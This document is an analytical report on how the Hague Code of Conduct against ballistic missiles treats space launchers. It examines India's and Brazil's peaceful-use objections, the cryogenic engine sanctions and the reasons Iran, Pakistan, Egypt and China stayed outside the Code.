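# Space launchers, peaceful use and the states outside the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles

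## What the Hague Code asks of states that launch missiles and space rockets

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (the Hague Code, or the Code) is a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological). It opened in The Hague in November 2002, and 145 states have accepted it. These subscribing states promise restraint in building and testing such missiles. They also promise to send one another a yearly outline of their missile and space programmes and a notice before each launch. There is no equivalent treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), says in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct* that there are "no treaty-based limits on the proliferation, acquisition or use of missiles".

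The yearly outlines and the notices also cover space launchers, the rockets that put satellites into orbit, and this has been contentious from the start. India, Brazil and others complained that including civilian rockets in a text against missiles casts doubt on the right to develop such rockets (the peaceful-use objection). The wording gives this objection some support, but less than these states suggest.

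### Two kinds of rocket, one export list

A ballistic missile is a weapon powered by rocket engines for only the first part of its flight. After the engines stop, gravity determines most of the remaining path, as it does for a thrown stone. A space launcher, called a "space launch vehicle" (SLV) in official texts, has similar engines and stages, but it keeps accelerating until its load is moving fast enough to stay in orbit. A long-range missile carries a warhead that must survive re-entry into the atmosphere, while a launcher carries a satellite and releases it.

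Ballistic missiles and space rockets have been closely related from the start. According to *The HCoC and Space* (Maitre and Brillatz-Moreau, 2022), the United States and the Soviet Union both developed their missiles and space rockets from the German V2 missile. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, flew in August 1957, and a closely related rocket put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit that October.

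Governments that sell rocket technology have treated missiles and space rockets together since 1987, when a group of them set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The regime is informal and has no treaty. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, lists 35 members. They agree on a list of goods to control and apply it through their own export laws. Category I, the top of the list, includes complete rockets that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The entry for these rockets in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) lists ballistic missiles, space launchers and sounding rockets (research rockets that don't reach orbit) together.

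Because of how range and payload are defined, those two numbers cover more rockets than they appear to. "Range" means the farthest the rocket could travel over the Earth's surface with full tanks, on the path that maximises distance, whatever its owner plans to do with it. A sounding rocket that goes nearly straight up is therefore judged by how far it could fly on a flatter path. "Payload" means warheads and their fittings on a missile, and satellites and their fittings on a launcher. Exporting governments must also allow for the trade-off between range and payload, since a rocket advertised as carrying 800 kg over 250 km may well be able to carry 500 kg beyond 300 km. Even a small launcher that lifts perhaps 150 kg into orbit will nearly always fall in Category I, because carrying 500 kg over 300 km takes only a fraction of orbital speed.

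The members' guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I goods, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, and members must not approve any export of production facilities. No member can veto another's sale. Category II covers rockets of the same range with lighter payloads and a long list of parts and materials. Governments have more discretion over these exports because many of the goods have civilian uses.

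The guidelines also state that the MTCR is "not designed to impede national space programs", provided that these could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. But the same official page describes the technology in a launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. If so, very few launcher programmes can meet the condition. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, writes in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026) that for decades Washington treated the presumption of denial as a policy of denial, even towards close allies. A White House policy of August 2026 now directs departments to promote launcher exports to allies and partners, though Wilson notes that the detailed regulations still do not reflect earlier policy changes of this kind.

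*Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen, 2022) traces the Code's first draft to discussions among members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) between 1999 and 2001. European governments then took the draft outside the MTCR and hosted two open conferences in 2002, and 93 states subscribed at the launch that November. Before the launch, negotiators loosened the text and dropped a clause that had offered benefits to states giving up their programmes.

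### What the clauses require

The text still bears its drafting title, *International Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, and runs to a few pages. It opens with principles, four of which concern space. In 2e, the subscribing states confirm their commitment to a 1996 UN declaration on space cooperation for the benefit of all states, taking particular account of the needs of developing countries. Under 2f, no state should be shut out from "the benefits of space for peaceful purposes", but a state that enjoys them must not contribute to the spread of ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Under 2g, nobody should use a launcher programme to conceal a missile programme. In 2h, the states recognise a need for "appropriate transparency measures" on both kinds of programme.

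The first half of 2f is the closest the Code comes to a guarantee for civilian rocketry, but it is a weak one, because it concerns the *benefits* of space and does not settle whether a state may have its own rocket. A state that pays a foreign company to launch its weather satellite enjoys those benefits in full. The word "right" does not appear anywhere in the Code, though it does appear in the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2024), whose sponsors invited the remaining states to join "bearing in mind the right to use space for peaceful purposes". But no clause in the Code forbids or limits a launcher programme. Barré and Maitre (2021), in *The HCoC and Space*, a brief from the EU-funded project that promotes the Code, take this to mean that the Code does not aim to impede national space programmes at all, which is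 correct as far as prohibitions go.

Under 3a of the general measures, states undertake to abide by the three main space treaties, which cover the uses of outer space, liability for damage and the registration of objects in orbit. In 3c, the central promise, they undertake to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, including by cutting existing stocks where possible. The drafters left space launchers out of this promise, so a subscribing state can double its number of satellite launches without breaking it.

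Clauses 3d and 3e set different rules for helping other countries with missiles and with space launchers. Under 3e, states promise not to assist any missile programme in a country that might be acquiring weapons of mass destruction in breach of its treaty obligations. Under 3d, they promise "necessary vigilance" when they consider assisting a launcher programme "in any other country", because such programmes may serve to conceal missile work. Vigilance is a milder duty than refusal, but it applies to every launcher programme abroad, even in a state with a clean record on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That makes 3d the clause in the Code most likely to support the peaceful-use objection.

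Then come the confidence-building measures, steps meant to reduce suspicion without limiting any weapon. The duties for missiles and for launchers run side by side:

| Measure | Ballistic missiles | Space launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual declaration | Outline of missile policy; details of systems and land launch sites are examples of further openness | Outline of launcher policy and of land launch sites, within the limits of commercial confidentiality |
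| Launches in the past year | Number and generic class | Number and generic class |
| Foreign observers at launch sites | No provision | States consider inviting them, as a voluntary step |
| Pre-launch notification | Generic class, time window, launch area, direction | Generic class, time window, launch area, direction |

The Code comes closest to treating a launcher as a missile in the last row, where one clause covers both and requires the same message for both. The reason is practical, since a neighbour's radar operators who see a large rocket climbing have little time to decide what it is. The first and third rows show that the Code asks more of civilian rocketry on two points, though it allows for commercial confidentiality. Launch sites are part of the declaration itself for launchers but only a suggestion for missiles, and foreign visitors are mentioned only for space centres. *The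 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, by Brockmann and Héau in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that France acted on the visitors' provision in December 2022, when it showed observers from subscribing and non-subscribing states around its spaceport in French Guiana.

The launcher declarations cover only "expendable" rockets, those that fly once. The clause on notifications does not include that word, so on a plain reading it also covers reusable rockets, but practice seems unsettled. The Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCoC Newsletter* (2026) mentions a panel in May 2026 on extending notifications to reusable launchers, which suggests that not everyone thinks the duty already exists.

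A state posts its notice on a restricted website that Austria runs for the subscribing states, all of which can read it. The sender largely decides how much detail to give, because under the Code a notice "should include such information as" the four items in the table. The Code also sets no deadline for giving notice. This became an issue in the summer of 2026, after China, which is outside the Code, fired a submarine-launched missile into the Pacific. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), the US State Department complained that China's notice came only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail. Finland's Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) reproduces a text of 11 August in which 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches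 and space launches. All 41 subscribe to the Code, and their request goes beyond what it requires.

Under 4c, carrying out the Code's openness measures "does not serve as justification for the programmes" to which they apply. A government therefore cannot cite its notices of missile tests as proof that the missile is legitimate. Van Diepen lists this among the drafters' main concerns: they did not want the Code to "legitimize" missile programmes that they were trying to stop. 4c makes no exception for space launchers, so a civilian space agency that declares its sites, invites visitors and announces each launch does not thereby justify its programme. Its openness may make other states more confident, which is the hope expressed in 2h, but they remain free to suspect the programme.

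### What the Code lacks

The Code is a political commitment with no legal force, and states subscribe to it rather than ratify it. According to Van Diepen, the founders chose this form because they wanted an agreement that every country could carry out and that could be negotiated quickly. Maitre and Héau (2020), in *The HCoC*, add that states with missiles would have opposed a binding text. A ban on ballistic missiles was not achievable because the major powers rely on them for nuclear deterrence, and most other states would not accept a treaty that let only some countries keep them.

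Nobody checks the declarations, and NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)* points out that there are no inspections or penalties. Because the declarations and launch notices are not public, outsiders cannot tell how many states send them. Some large subscribers were slow to give notice of launches. According to NTI, US officials reportedly agreed to do so for most American missile and satellite launches only in May 2010, more than seven years after the United States subscribed. Brockmann and Héau find the Code's effect on the spread of missiles over twenty years "difficult to discern", and the public record does not seem to support a firmer conclusion.

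The Code has no export controls of its own. It contains no list of goods and no threshold like the MTCR's 500 kg payload and 300 km range, and it doesn't define "ballistic missile" or "space launch vehicle". Under clauses 3d and 3e, each government decides what vigilance means. A supplier that refuses to sell a rocket engine to a foreign space agency therefore does so under its own national law, often in line with the MTCR list. The Code may provide an argument for the refusal, but joining it does not entitle a state to buy from suppliers, and states outside it are still subject to MTCR restrictions.

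Changing any of this is hard because the subscribing states take every decision by consensus of those present. At the 2022 meeting, several of them wanted clearer definitions of the launches that call for a notice, and wanted the Code to cover cruise missiles, which fly under power for most of their route. They got neither, and the meeting ended early in a quarrel over how its public statement should mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Brockmann and Héau, the number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, while the number with cruise missiles rose from 3 to at least 25.

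### Who has subscribed

This report uses 145 as the number of subscribing states, though sources differ slightly. The list at nonproliferation.eu, the website of the EU-funded project, has 145 names, with Qatar the latest, and the 41 governments used the same figure in August 2026. NTI's page gives 146 in its heading, but its chronology lists Qatar as the 145th state to subscribe, in March 2024, and records none after it.

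The list includes the United States, Russia, Britain and France, and India since 2016. It also includes the Holy See, San Marino, Tuvalu and many other states that have never launched anything, so the total overstates the Code's reach. The states missing from it include Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Four of these nine, China, Iran, Israel and North Korea, have put satellites into orbit on their own rockets, and nearly all have built or bought ballistic missiles. The exception is Brazil, which renounced military ballistic missiles in 1995, by Van Diepen's account. Barré and Maitre count it among the countries still working towards a space launcher.

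## India, Brazil and the right to peaceful rocket technology

According to *Stuck on the Launch Pad* (Smith 2002), an early analysis of the Code's opening, Brazil was the only one of the MTCR's 33 members that did not join at the time, although it had belonged to the group since 1995 and had no missile force to protect. India, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and was building longer-range missiles to carry them, did not join either. Despite their military differences, both governments said that rules against missiles should not hinder civilian rockets.

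Their absence from the conference was not a separate protest, because only states planning to subscribe could attend, according to a Danish official cited in Kerr's *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*.

### What India and Brazil said

The Ministry of External Affairs announced India's refusal on 15 November 2002, ten days before the conference. It complained that the final text referred to missile development and space launchers "without the proper distinction". India found this "amalgamation" hard to accept, along with "the implied questioning of the right to peaceful uses of technology". It was objecting both to the drafting and to what readers would infer about any state that builds launchers.

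Ahlström reports in *Non-proliferation of ballistic missiles* that India also had a practical worry. Throughout the talks, it objected to wording that suggested launchers and missiles were technologically equivalent, because it expected such wording to make other countries less willing to cooperate with its civilian programme.

On 7 October, some weeks before the refusal, India's representative Rakesh Sood spoke in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee 7th meeting* (2002), he did not mention the Code by name and mainly criticised export controls run by "select groups of countries". He said these groups had done "immense damage to the peaceful developmental efforts of developing countries" by denying them dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. He gave no figures or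 examples. India wanted a transparent system of export controls that would leave peaceful uses alone, rather than an end to controls. It also wanted stronger norms against the spread of missiles, provided they came from multilateral agreements based on "equal and undiminished security".

Brazil spoke two days later and asked for more. Smith quotes the milder half of its argument, an appeal to the legitimate aspirations of all states to enjoy the benefits of space technology. In the next sentence, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee 8th meeting* (2002), Brazil's delegate concluded that nobody should restrict "the unimpeded transfer of technology" for peaceful space programmes. Taken literally, that is incompatible with the MTCR's presumption of denial. Yet Brazil had agreed to apply the MTCR guidelines, and in the same speech its delegate called supply-side controls "an important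 tool" against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. Brazil probably meant that governments should control military rockets and exempt civilian ones, but the MTCR's list makes no such exemption.

Brazil may have had other reasons for staying out. Its delegate said that all states should negotiate treaties on disarmament and non-proliferation, and worried about a tendency to settle universal questions in smaller groups. A Brazilian ambassador, Antonio Guerreiro, had just chaired a UN expert panel on missiles, and Brazil wanted that panel's report to guide future negotiations, but the Code had originated in the MTCR.

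Both governments were asking for a bargain that other arms agreements already contain. Ahlström observes that most such agreements limit a technology's military uses and make its peaceful uses easier. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, for example, states that renounce nuclear weapons keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and all parties promise to help one another with equipment and knowledge. Brazil's delegate praised the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because its programmes for peaceful chemistry were a "fundamental pillar" for developing countries.

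A developing state that subscribes to the Code commits to being open about its civilian rockets but gets no promise of technology in return. This part of the objection is strong, and it would still apply if the drafters had dealt with missiles and launchers in separate documents.

### The cryogenic engine sale

By 2002, India had long complained about export controls. Chaurasiya (2024) describes India as a long-standing target of these controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, cites India's 1974 nuclear explosion as the background to its creation. For India's space programme, the best-known refusal came in the early 1990s and concerned one type of rocket engine.

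A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Hydrogen stays liquid only below about −253 °C and oxygen below about −183 °C, so the engine is hard to build and its fuel hard to store. But a kilogram of this propellant gives more push than a kilogram of any other in common use. That matters most in a launcher's top stage, where any weight saved can go into the satellite. India wanted such a stage for the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), a rocket it was planning for communications satellites of around two tonnes. These satellites work about 36,000 km up, in an orbit that keeps them above the same point on the equator, and no Indian rocket could put one there.

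In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad, to buy engines and learn how to make them. The US government objected that the deal broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the MTCR, but a 1990 US law allowed sanctions on foreign organisations that traded in goods on the MTCR's list. In May 1992 the US imposed two years of sanctions on both ISRO and Glavkosmos.

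Russia, which had inherited the contract, held out for about another year before agreeing in July 1993 to withhold the know-how and follow the MTCR's guidelines. In return, Washington opened the market for launching Western commercial satellites to Russian rockets and brought Russia into the space station project. India eventually got seven finished engine stages, but not the knowledge needed to build its own. The first GSLV flew in April 2001 with one of these Russian stages as its upper stage. ISRO's own cryogenic stage failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia backed out.

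The United States had grounds to object under the MTCR, whose list covers individual stages as well as whole rockets, and the technology for making them. India was outside the NPT and had already adapted a motor from one of its launchers for its Agni missile. But a hydrogen engine is probably the part of a launcher that a missile builder needs least. The fuel boils away, so a missile that burned it could not be kept ready to launch for long, and no country has fielded one.

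The CIA was later concerned about a different Indian rocket, the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), which has no cryogenic stage. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Missile Update* (2002), the agency reported that India could turn the PSLV into an intercontinental missile within a year or two of deciding to.

Many Indians suspected a commercial motive, since American and French companies had also offered India engines, at higher prices. That suspicion is hard to prove, because a government that simply applied the MTCR's list would also have objected to the sale. Still, India saw the episode as evidence that suppliers would block a plainly civilian purchase, and that a seller would give way if offered something better. An Indian official could easily read the Code's later call for "necessary vigilance" as approval of what Washington had done.

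### Argentina and South Africa

India had nuclear weapons and had refused to join the NPT, which weakens its grievance because suppliers could say they were reacting to its conduct. India could not meet the general standard that Japan put to the UN in 2002, in a submission Smith quotes. Japan argued that, because launchers resemble missiles, countries that say they are building launchers should be "in full compliance" with the treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

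In the early 1990s Argentina scrapped the Condor II, a ballistic missile it was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing, and then joined the MTCR and the NPT. It supported the Code and was among the first to subscribe, but at The Hague both Argentina and Ukraine insisted that the Code must not block access to launcher technology or to the peaceful use of space. Argentina argued that decisions about cooperation should take account of "the general behaviour" of the state concerned. Smith calls this a natural position for a country that had given up missiles and joined the relevant regimes, yet still found that export controls blocked its access to launcher technology.

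Argentina's case therefore supports the objection better than India's does. Argentina proposed judging the buyer rather than the rocket, and by that standard it had earned better treatment than it got. But its experience also weakens the case for staying out of the Code. Suppliers had turned Argentina down under their own export laws before the Code existed. Refusing to subscribe would not have changed those laws, and Argentina evidently saw no advantage in it.

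South Africa also subscribed to the Code, but with less enthusiasm. On 2 October 2002 its delegate told the First Committee that early drafts had "not managed to adequately address" the use of space for peaceful purposes. In the same speech, excerpted in the Acronym Institute's *UN First Committee General Debate*, the delegate called for the Code to include a goal of disarmament. The final text has no such goal, apart from a promise to reduce missile stocks "where possible". According to Smith, Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa all stressed the peaceful uses of space in that debate, but only South Africa later subscribed. Smith infers that it did so despite serious misgivings.

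Developing countries were not the only ones to make this point. Russia told the same committee that efforts against missile proliferation should "guarantee the legal right of each and every state" to develop space peacefully. It subscribed to the Code in November, although the final text contains no such guarantee. A government could therefore share India's concern about civilian rockets and still accept the Code, which suggests that the concern alone does not explain India's refusal.

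### Whether the Code confuses launchers with missiles

Smith found India's complaint that the Code fails to distinguish launchers from missiles "a little spurious", because the text carefully separates the two. Smith is right about the wording, since launchers have their own declarations and fall outside the promise of restraint. The drafters had also removed a passage that India had good reason to dislike. Kerr reports that the previous draft mentioned "similarities" between launcher and missile programmes and that the final text does not.

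Smith goes too far, though, in adding that the Code clearly endorses the right to peaceful uses of space. The Code never mentions such a right, and the negotiators weakened the wording on peaceful use. An earlier article, Smith (2002), in *Rules for the Road*, quotes the draft that governments discussed in Paris that February, which said that states "must be able to continue to reap the benefits" of using space peacefully. Several delegations in Paris asked for stronger language, according to Ahlström, but the final version says only that states "should not be excluded" from those benefits.

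India's other complaint, about the "implied questioning" of a right, has more support. On the second day of the conference, Mike O'Brien, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that declarations and launch notices would raise confidence, for instance, that launcher programmes "are not being used as cover for ballistic missile programmes". The Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26* reproduces his statement. A measure with that aim only makes sense if other governments already have doubts about launchers, so India had grounds for its complaint, even though the doubts may be reasonable.

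Germany and Britain replied at The Hague that the Code did not block the peaceful use of space. Britain added that states with genuine civilian launcher programmes had nothing to fear, and that the Code could strengthen cooperation. They described accurately what the Code forbids, but India had complained of suspicion, not of a ban. The reassurance also depends on which programmes count as genuine. The Code leaves that decision to each supplier, and India had already seen in the dispute over the cryogenic engine how one powerful government might decide.

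India may also have had reasons that it did not give in its statement. In August 2002 an EU official said that one country feared the Code would force it to abide by other agreements such as the NPT. Smith thinks the country was either India or Pakistan. The fear had some basis, because the Code's principles include wider adherence to multilateral disarmament agreements, and India had rejected the NPT for decades. A complaint about civilian rockets was easier to defend in public than a wish to avoid new commitments on nuclear weapons, and it won more sympathy from other developing states.

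The Code's practical demands seem to have mattered less. India and Pakistan already notified each other of missile tests, and Smith concludes that such measures did not keep them out of the Code. He gives more weight to the Code's origins in the MTCR and to a wider sense of discrimination over nuclear disarmament, export controls and launcher technology.

### Access to space and access to launcher technology

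Much of the dispute comes from using "peaceful use" to mean both access to space and access to launcher technology. A country has access to space if it can put a satellite into orbit, on its own rocket or another country's or company's, and use what the satellite provides. It has access to launcher technology if it can obtain the engines, materials and know-how to build the rocket. Smith draws this distinction in reply to Britain's speech at The Hague, saying that the issue was access to technology, not access to space.

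Throughout the dispute over rocket engine technology, India could have its satellites launched abroad but could not buy the technology to launch them itself. In July 1992, two months after Washington imposed sanctions on ISRO, a European Ariane rocket launched the Indian communications satellite INSAT-2A. Another Ariane launched INSAT-2B in July 1993, within days of Russia's decision to withhold the engine know-how.

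The Code leaves the same gap. It kept peaceful uses of space open, as Britain and Germany could point out, but it did nothing to help a country trying to build a better rocket, as India could reply.

The difference mattered a great deal to India and Brazil, though it hardly matters to most subscribing states, which have no plans for a launcher. A country that relies on foreign rockets must pay foreign prices and wait for a place on the launch schedule, and it may lose the service in a political dispute. It also misses the engineering experience of building its own rockets. These are good reasons to want a launcher, but they do not show that other countries must help build it.

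The phrase "right to peaceful uses of technology" covers both a state's freedom to develop its own launcher without anyone's permission and a claim that states with the technology must sell or share it. Space law supports the freedom, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space open for all states to use, and no clause in the Code removes it. Brazil's demand for "unimpeded transfer" was a claim of the second kind, which has a much weaker legal basis. Even the 1996 UN declaration that the Code endorses leaves states free to decide how they take part in space cooperation.

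The drafters could have made a limited promise to share technology, but it would have been hard to write. Ahlström sees little chance that states could cooperate on launchers without also passing on knowledge useful for missiles. If so, a general promise to help with launchers would also be a promise to help with missiles. That is a good reason not to promise all launcher technology to every state, but a weaker reason to deny Argentina whatever is denied to a state with a missile programme, or to treat a hydrogen engine like a solid-fuel motor that a missile could use almost unchanged.

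India eventually subscribed to the Code, although the wording it had objected to had not changed. The Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016) reports that India subscribed on 2 June 2016 and completed its entry into the MTCR on 27 June. In July 2025, India was still asking a UN working group on space security to give priority to "access to technology for peaceful and legitimate purposes" (Ray, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray*).

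## Why Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and China refused to subscribe

Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and China have stayed out of the Code, unlike India. Their public reasons have less to do with civilian rockets than India's did before it joined. Iran, Pakistan and Egypt have complained mainly about who wrote the Code and which weapons it leaves out. China has given almost no reasons, so outsiders have had to guess.

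Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and China all explained their positions on 26 October 2004, when the First Committee first voted on a resolution supporting the Code. The official record is the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 17th meeting* (2004).

### Three amendments and a vote

Chile presented the resolution on behalf of 114 sponsors and said it was "not open for amendment", but Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia and Pakistan proposed three amendments.

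The first concerned a line in the preamble on fighting the spread of weapons of mass destruction and of the systems that deliver them. The five states wanted the line to call for combating their "development" as well, and for doing so "in a comprehensive manner". Diplomats distinguish between horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to new countries, and vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. Adding "development" would have extended the line to vertical proliferation, and so to the missiles of the nuclear powers.

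The five also wanted the resolution to call the Code a "first practical step" instead of a practical step, and to encourage the United Nations to explore further ways of dealing with ballistic missiles. The draft did not say who should explore them. Iran pointed out that the word "first" came from the Code itself, and that the sponsors had mentioned the UN in an earlier version of their own resolution. Chile answered that the changes would upset a "delicate conceptual balance".

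Egypt and Iran asked for a day's delay so that delegations could read the amendments in writing. Chile refused, saying that only bullfighting justified prolonging agony. The committee then voted on each amendment, the whole resolution, and Iran's separate resolution on missiles.

| State | Add "development" | Add "first" | Name the UN | Resolution on the Code | Iran's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
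| Iran | For | For | For | Against | For |
| Egypt | For | For | For | Against | For |
| Pakistan | For | For | For | Abstained | For |
| China | No vote | No vote | For | For | For |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | For | Against |
| Total (for–against–abstaining) | 21–103–8 | 17–104–10 | 23–103–6 | 137–2–16 | 98–2–60 |

Some states criticised the sponsors for rushing the resolution. Oman's delegate had intended to vote for it and still thought it a good text, but did not take part in the vote because the sponsors would not delay it. Sudan, a subscribing state, voted in favour but said that it too would have preferred a delay. Although Russia had also subscribed, it voted to add the word "first" and a mention of the UN to the text.

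So the complaint about process had some basis, at least in the case of the resolution. But the sponsors had the Code's terms to protect. By then 117 states had accepted the Code, and a resolution that called it a first step, with the next to be taken by the UN, might have encouraged other states to reopen those terms.

### Iran and the UN expert panel on missiles

Even before the Code existed, Iran wanted the UN to deal with missiles. In 2000 it sponsored the General Assembly resolution that led to the UN expert panel on missiles, which Guerreiro of Brazil later chaired. The panel's subject was "the issue of missiles in all its aspects", which was broad enough to cover cruise missiles and the arsenals of the nuclear powers. MTCR members held many of the seats, according to Smith, although nearly all MTCR states had abstained on the resolution. The European Union objected that the panel did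 not concentrate on ballistic missiles. Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing states, supported the panel.

Iran attended the Paris meeting on the draft Code in February 2002 but maintained that such talks belonged at the UN. It withdrew from the next meeting, in Madrid that June. In 2004 its delegate said that Iran had been "forced" to vote against the resolution because the sponsors would not discuss improvements. He said they had drafted the text "behind closed doors" and offered it on a "take-it-or-leave-it basis". He did not mention space launchers or criticise any particular clause of the Code.

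The case for the UN is reasonable. Every state has a seat there, whereas the Code began as a draft among a few dozen exporters. India, Mexico, Indonesia and Cuba made similar arguments that afternoon, and India's delegate objected to "exclusivist, ad hoc or club-based approaches". These states had very different interests in missiles, so the argument cannot be dismissed as an Iranian excuse.

The UN's efforts had achieved little, however. A second expert panel had failed to agree on conclusions earlier in 2004. Iran's new resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report and then for a third panel, which would meet in 2007 and 2008. UN officials estimated the total cost at about $830,000. The EU abstained, saying it was difficult to imagine the same mandate leading to agreed conclusions this time.

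More than twenty years later there is still no missile treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* lists a decision called "Missiles", which the General Assembly passed by 163 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. Such decisions do little more than keep a subject on the agenda.

Iran may also have had a motive it has not stated. It came out of its war with Iraq in the 1980s with a weak air force, and it built up ballistic missiles partly to make up for that. A promise of "maximum possible restraint" in developing and testing them would have restricted Iran more than it restricted most subscribing states. UN expert panels also work by consensus, so a single government can hold up a report, which suits a state that does not want limits soon.

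Smith reports that critics of the Code within the MTCR feared Iran's signature would make its Shahab missiles look respectable, so some insisted on the clause under which openness about a programme does not justify it. For Iran, that clause removed one of the few things it could have gained by subscribing, because it would have accepted restraint without getting any recognition of its missiles in return.

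### Pakistan and unequal arsenals

Pakistan objected mainly that the Code took no account of which states already had the most missiles. When the UN asked for views on a missile study, Pakistan replied that the missiles of developing countries were "of no significance" compared with the "massive delivery capabilities" of the nuclear powers and their allies. It wanted "an equitable framework" and observed that the states with the most formidable missiles were not ready to give them up.

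Smith, who quotes this reply, thought it exposed a real difficulty. If a rule against missiles exempts some countries' missiles, its drafters must think the problem is certain countries and not the weapon. The Code avoids this implication by setting the same standard of restraint for every state. But "maximum possible restraint" means something different for a state with thousands of warheads than for one trying to match a larger neighbour, and each government decides for itself how much restraint is possible.

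In 2004 Pakistan said that it was "obliged to respond to the missile threat in our region", by which it clearly meant India, and that the Code did not meet its security concerns. Its delegate criticised the drafting of the Code more mildly than Iran's and acknowledged that the negotiators had made "some effort" to accommodate states' concerns. He argued that the text had failed to win over several states with missiles because an ad hoc group had negotiated it. He added that the vote on the resolution might have gone quite differently if the sponsors had been willing to negotiate.

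India's decision to subscribe in 2016 offers a partial test of this explanation. Pakistan's rival had now made the same promise of restraint that Pakistan refused to make, yet Pakistan stayed out and was still abstaining on the UN resolution in 2020. India went on testing longer-range missiles, so one could argue that its promise changed nothing. If so, the same promise would hardly have constrained Pakistan either.

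Pakistan does not object to giving notice of launches either. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan tell each other about ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead, which is stricter than anything in the Code. Pakistan seems to prefer an arrangement with India, whose missiles worry it most, to a general one with well over a hundred countries. Like India, it has never joined the NPT, and it may also have feared that the Code would bind it to that treaty.

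Pakistan raised the peaceful uses of space in 2002, but by 2004 it no longer mentioned them when explaining its refusal to subscribe. It had less at stake on this issue than India or Brazil. It has never put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket and has relied on others, chiefly China, for launches.

### Egypt and the missing cruise missiles

Egypt gave the fullest criticism of the Code's contents. The MTCR members had first sent it a draft in 2000, and its delegate said the final text still had the gaps Egypt pointed out then. Some of them concerned peaceful uses, cooperation and assistance, so Egypt shared part of the Indian and Brazilian objection. The delegate spent longer on the Code's scope, objecting that it covered the spread of missiles but not their development, and ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles. It also left out what Egypt called "the most serious problem", the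 nuclear weapons that ballistic missiles carry.

Egypt's delegate said that cruise missiles, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, had been the most common type "in terms of use and proliferation", especially over the previous decade. The United States had fired them repeatedly at Iraq, and at Sudan and Afghanistan in August 1998. Smith quotes Alaa Issa as saying that missile use in those years had been "overwhelmingly directed from North to South".

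The complaint is therefore partly about fairness. In the 1980s and 1990s a developing country could buy or copy the Scud, a Soviet short-range ballistic missile, far more easily than an accurate cruise missile. Under a code limited to ballistic missiles, states would show restraint with the weapon that poorer states could get, but not with the cruise missiles that richer states were using against them. Algeria and Cuba also raised the issue of cruise missiles in 2004, and Syria called the Code "discriminatory and selective" for covering only one category of missile.

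The EU answered that ballistic missiles were "the overriding problem in the field of missiles". Treating them separately from cruise missiles makes technical sense. A ballistic missile covers 1,000 km in roughly ten minutes, while a typical cruise missile needs more than an hour, so prior notice matters more for ballistic launches.

But this reasoning supports only the Code's rules on notification. The promise of restraint is meant to slow the spread of vehicles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and cruise missiles can deliver them too. The EU conceded this at the same meeting when it named cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft among its growing concerns. Egypt had the stronger argument on this point, although the Code's narrow scope is a better reason to add a second agreement than to reject the first. Some of Egypt's allies also had their own interests at stake. In August 2005,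 ten months after calling for a "comprehensive" approach, Pakistan tested its own cruise missile, the Babur.

Egypt's complaint in 2002 that the talks fell short of a multilateral exercise is harder to judge. More than 80 states attended the talks in Paris, and negotiators changed the text afterwards. But Cuba, which took part in two of the meetings, said the main promoters had been unwilling to accept substantive changes. Mexico, which has no ballistic missiles to protect, also felt that the drafters had ignored important contributions, including its own.

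Egypt overstated its case when it called the defeat of the amendments an "overwhelming vote" against any further UN work on missiles. Minutes earlier, the committee had passed Iran's resolution, which called for more of that work.

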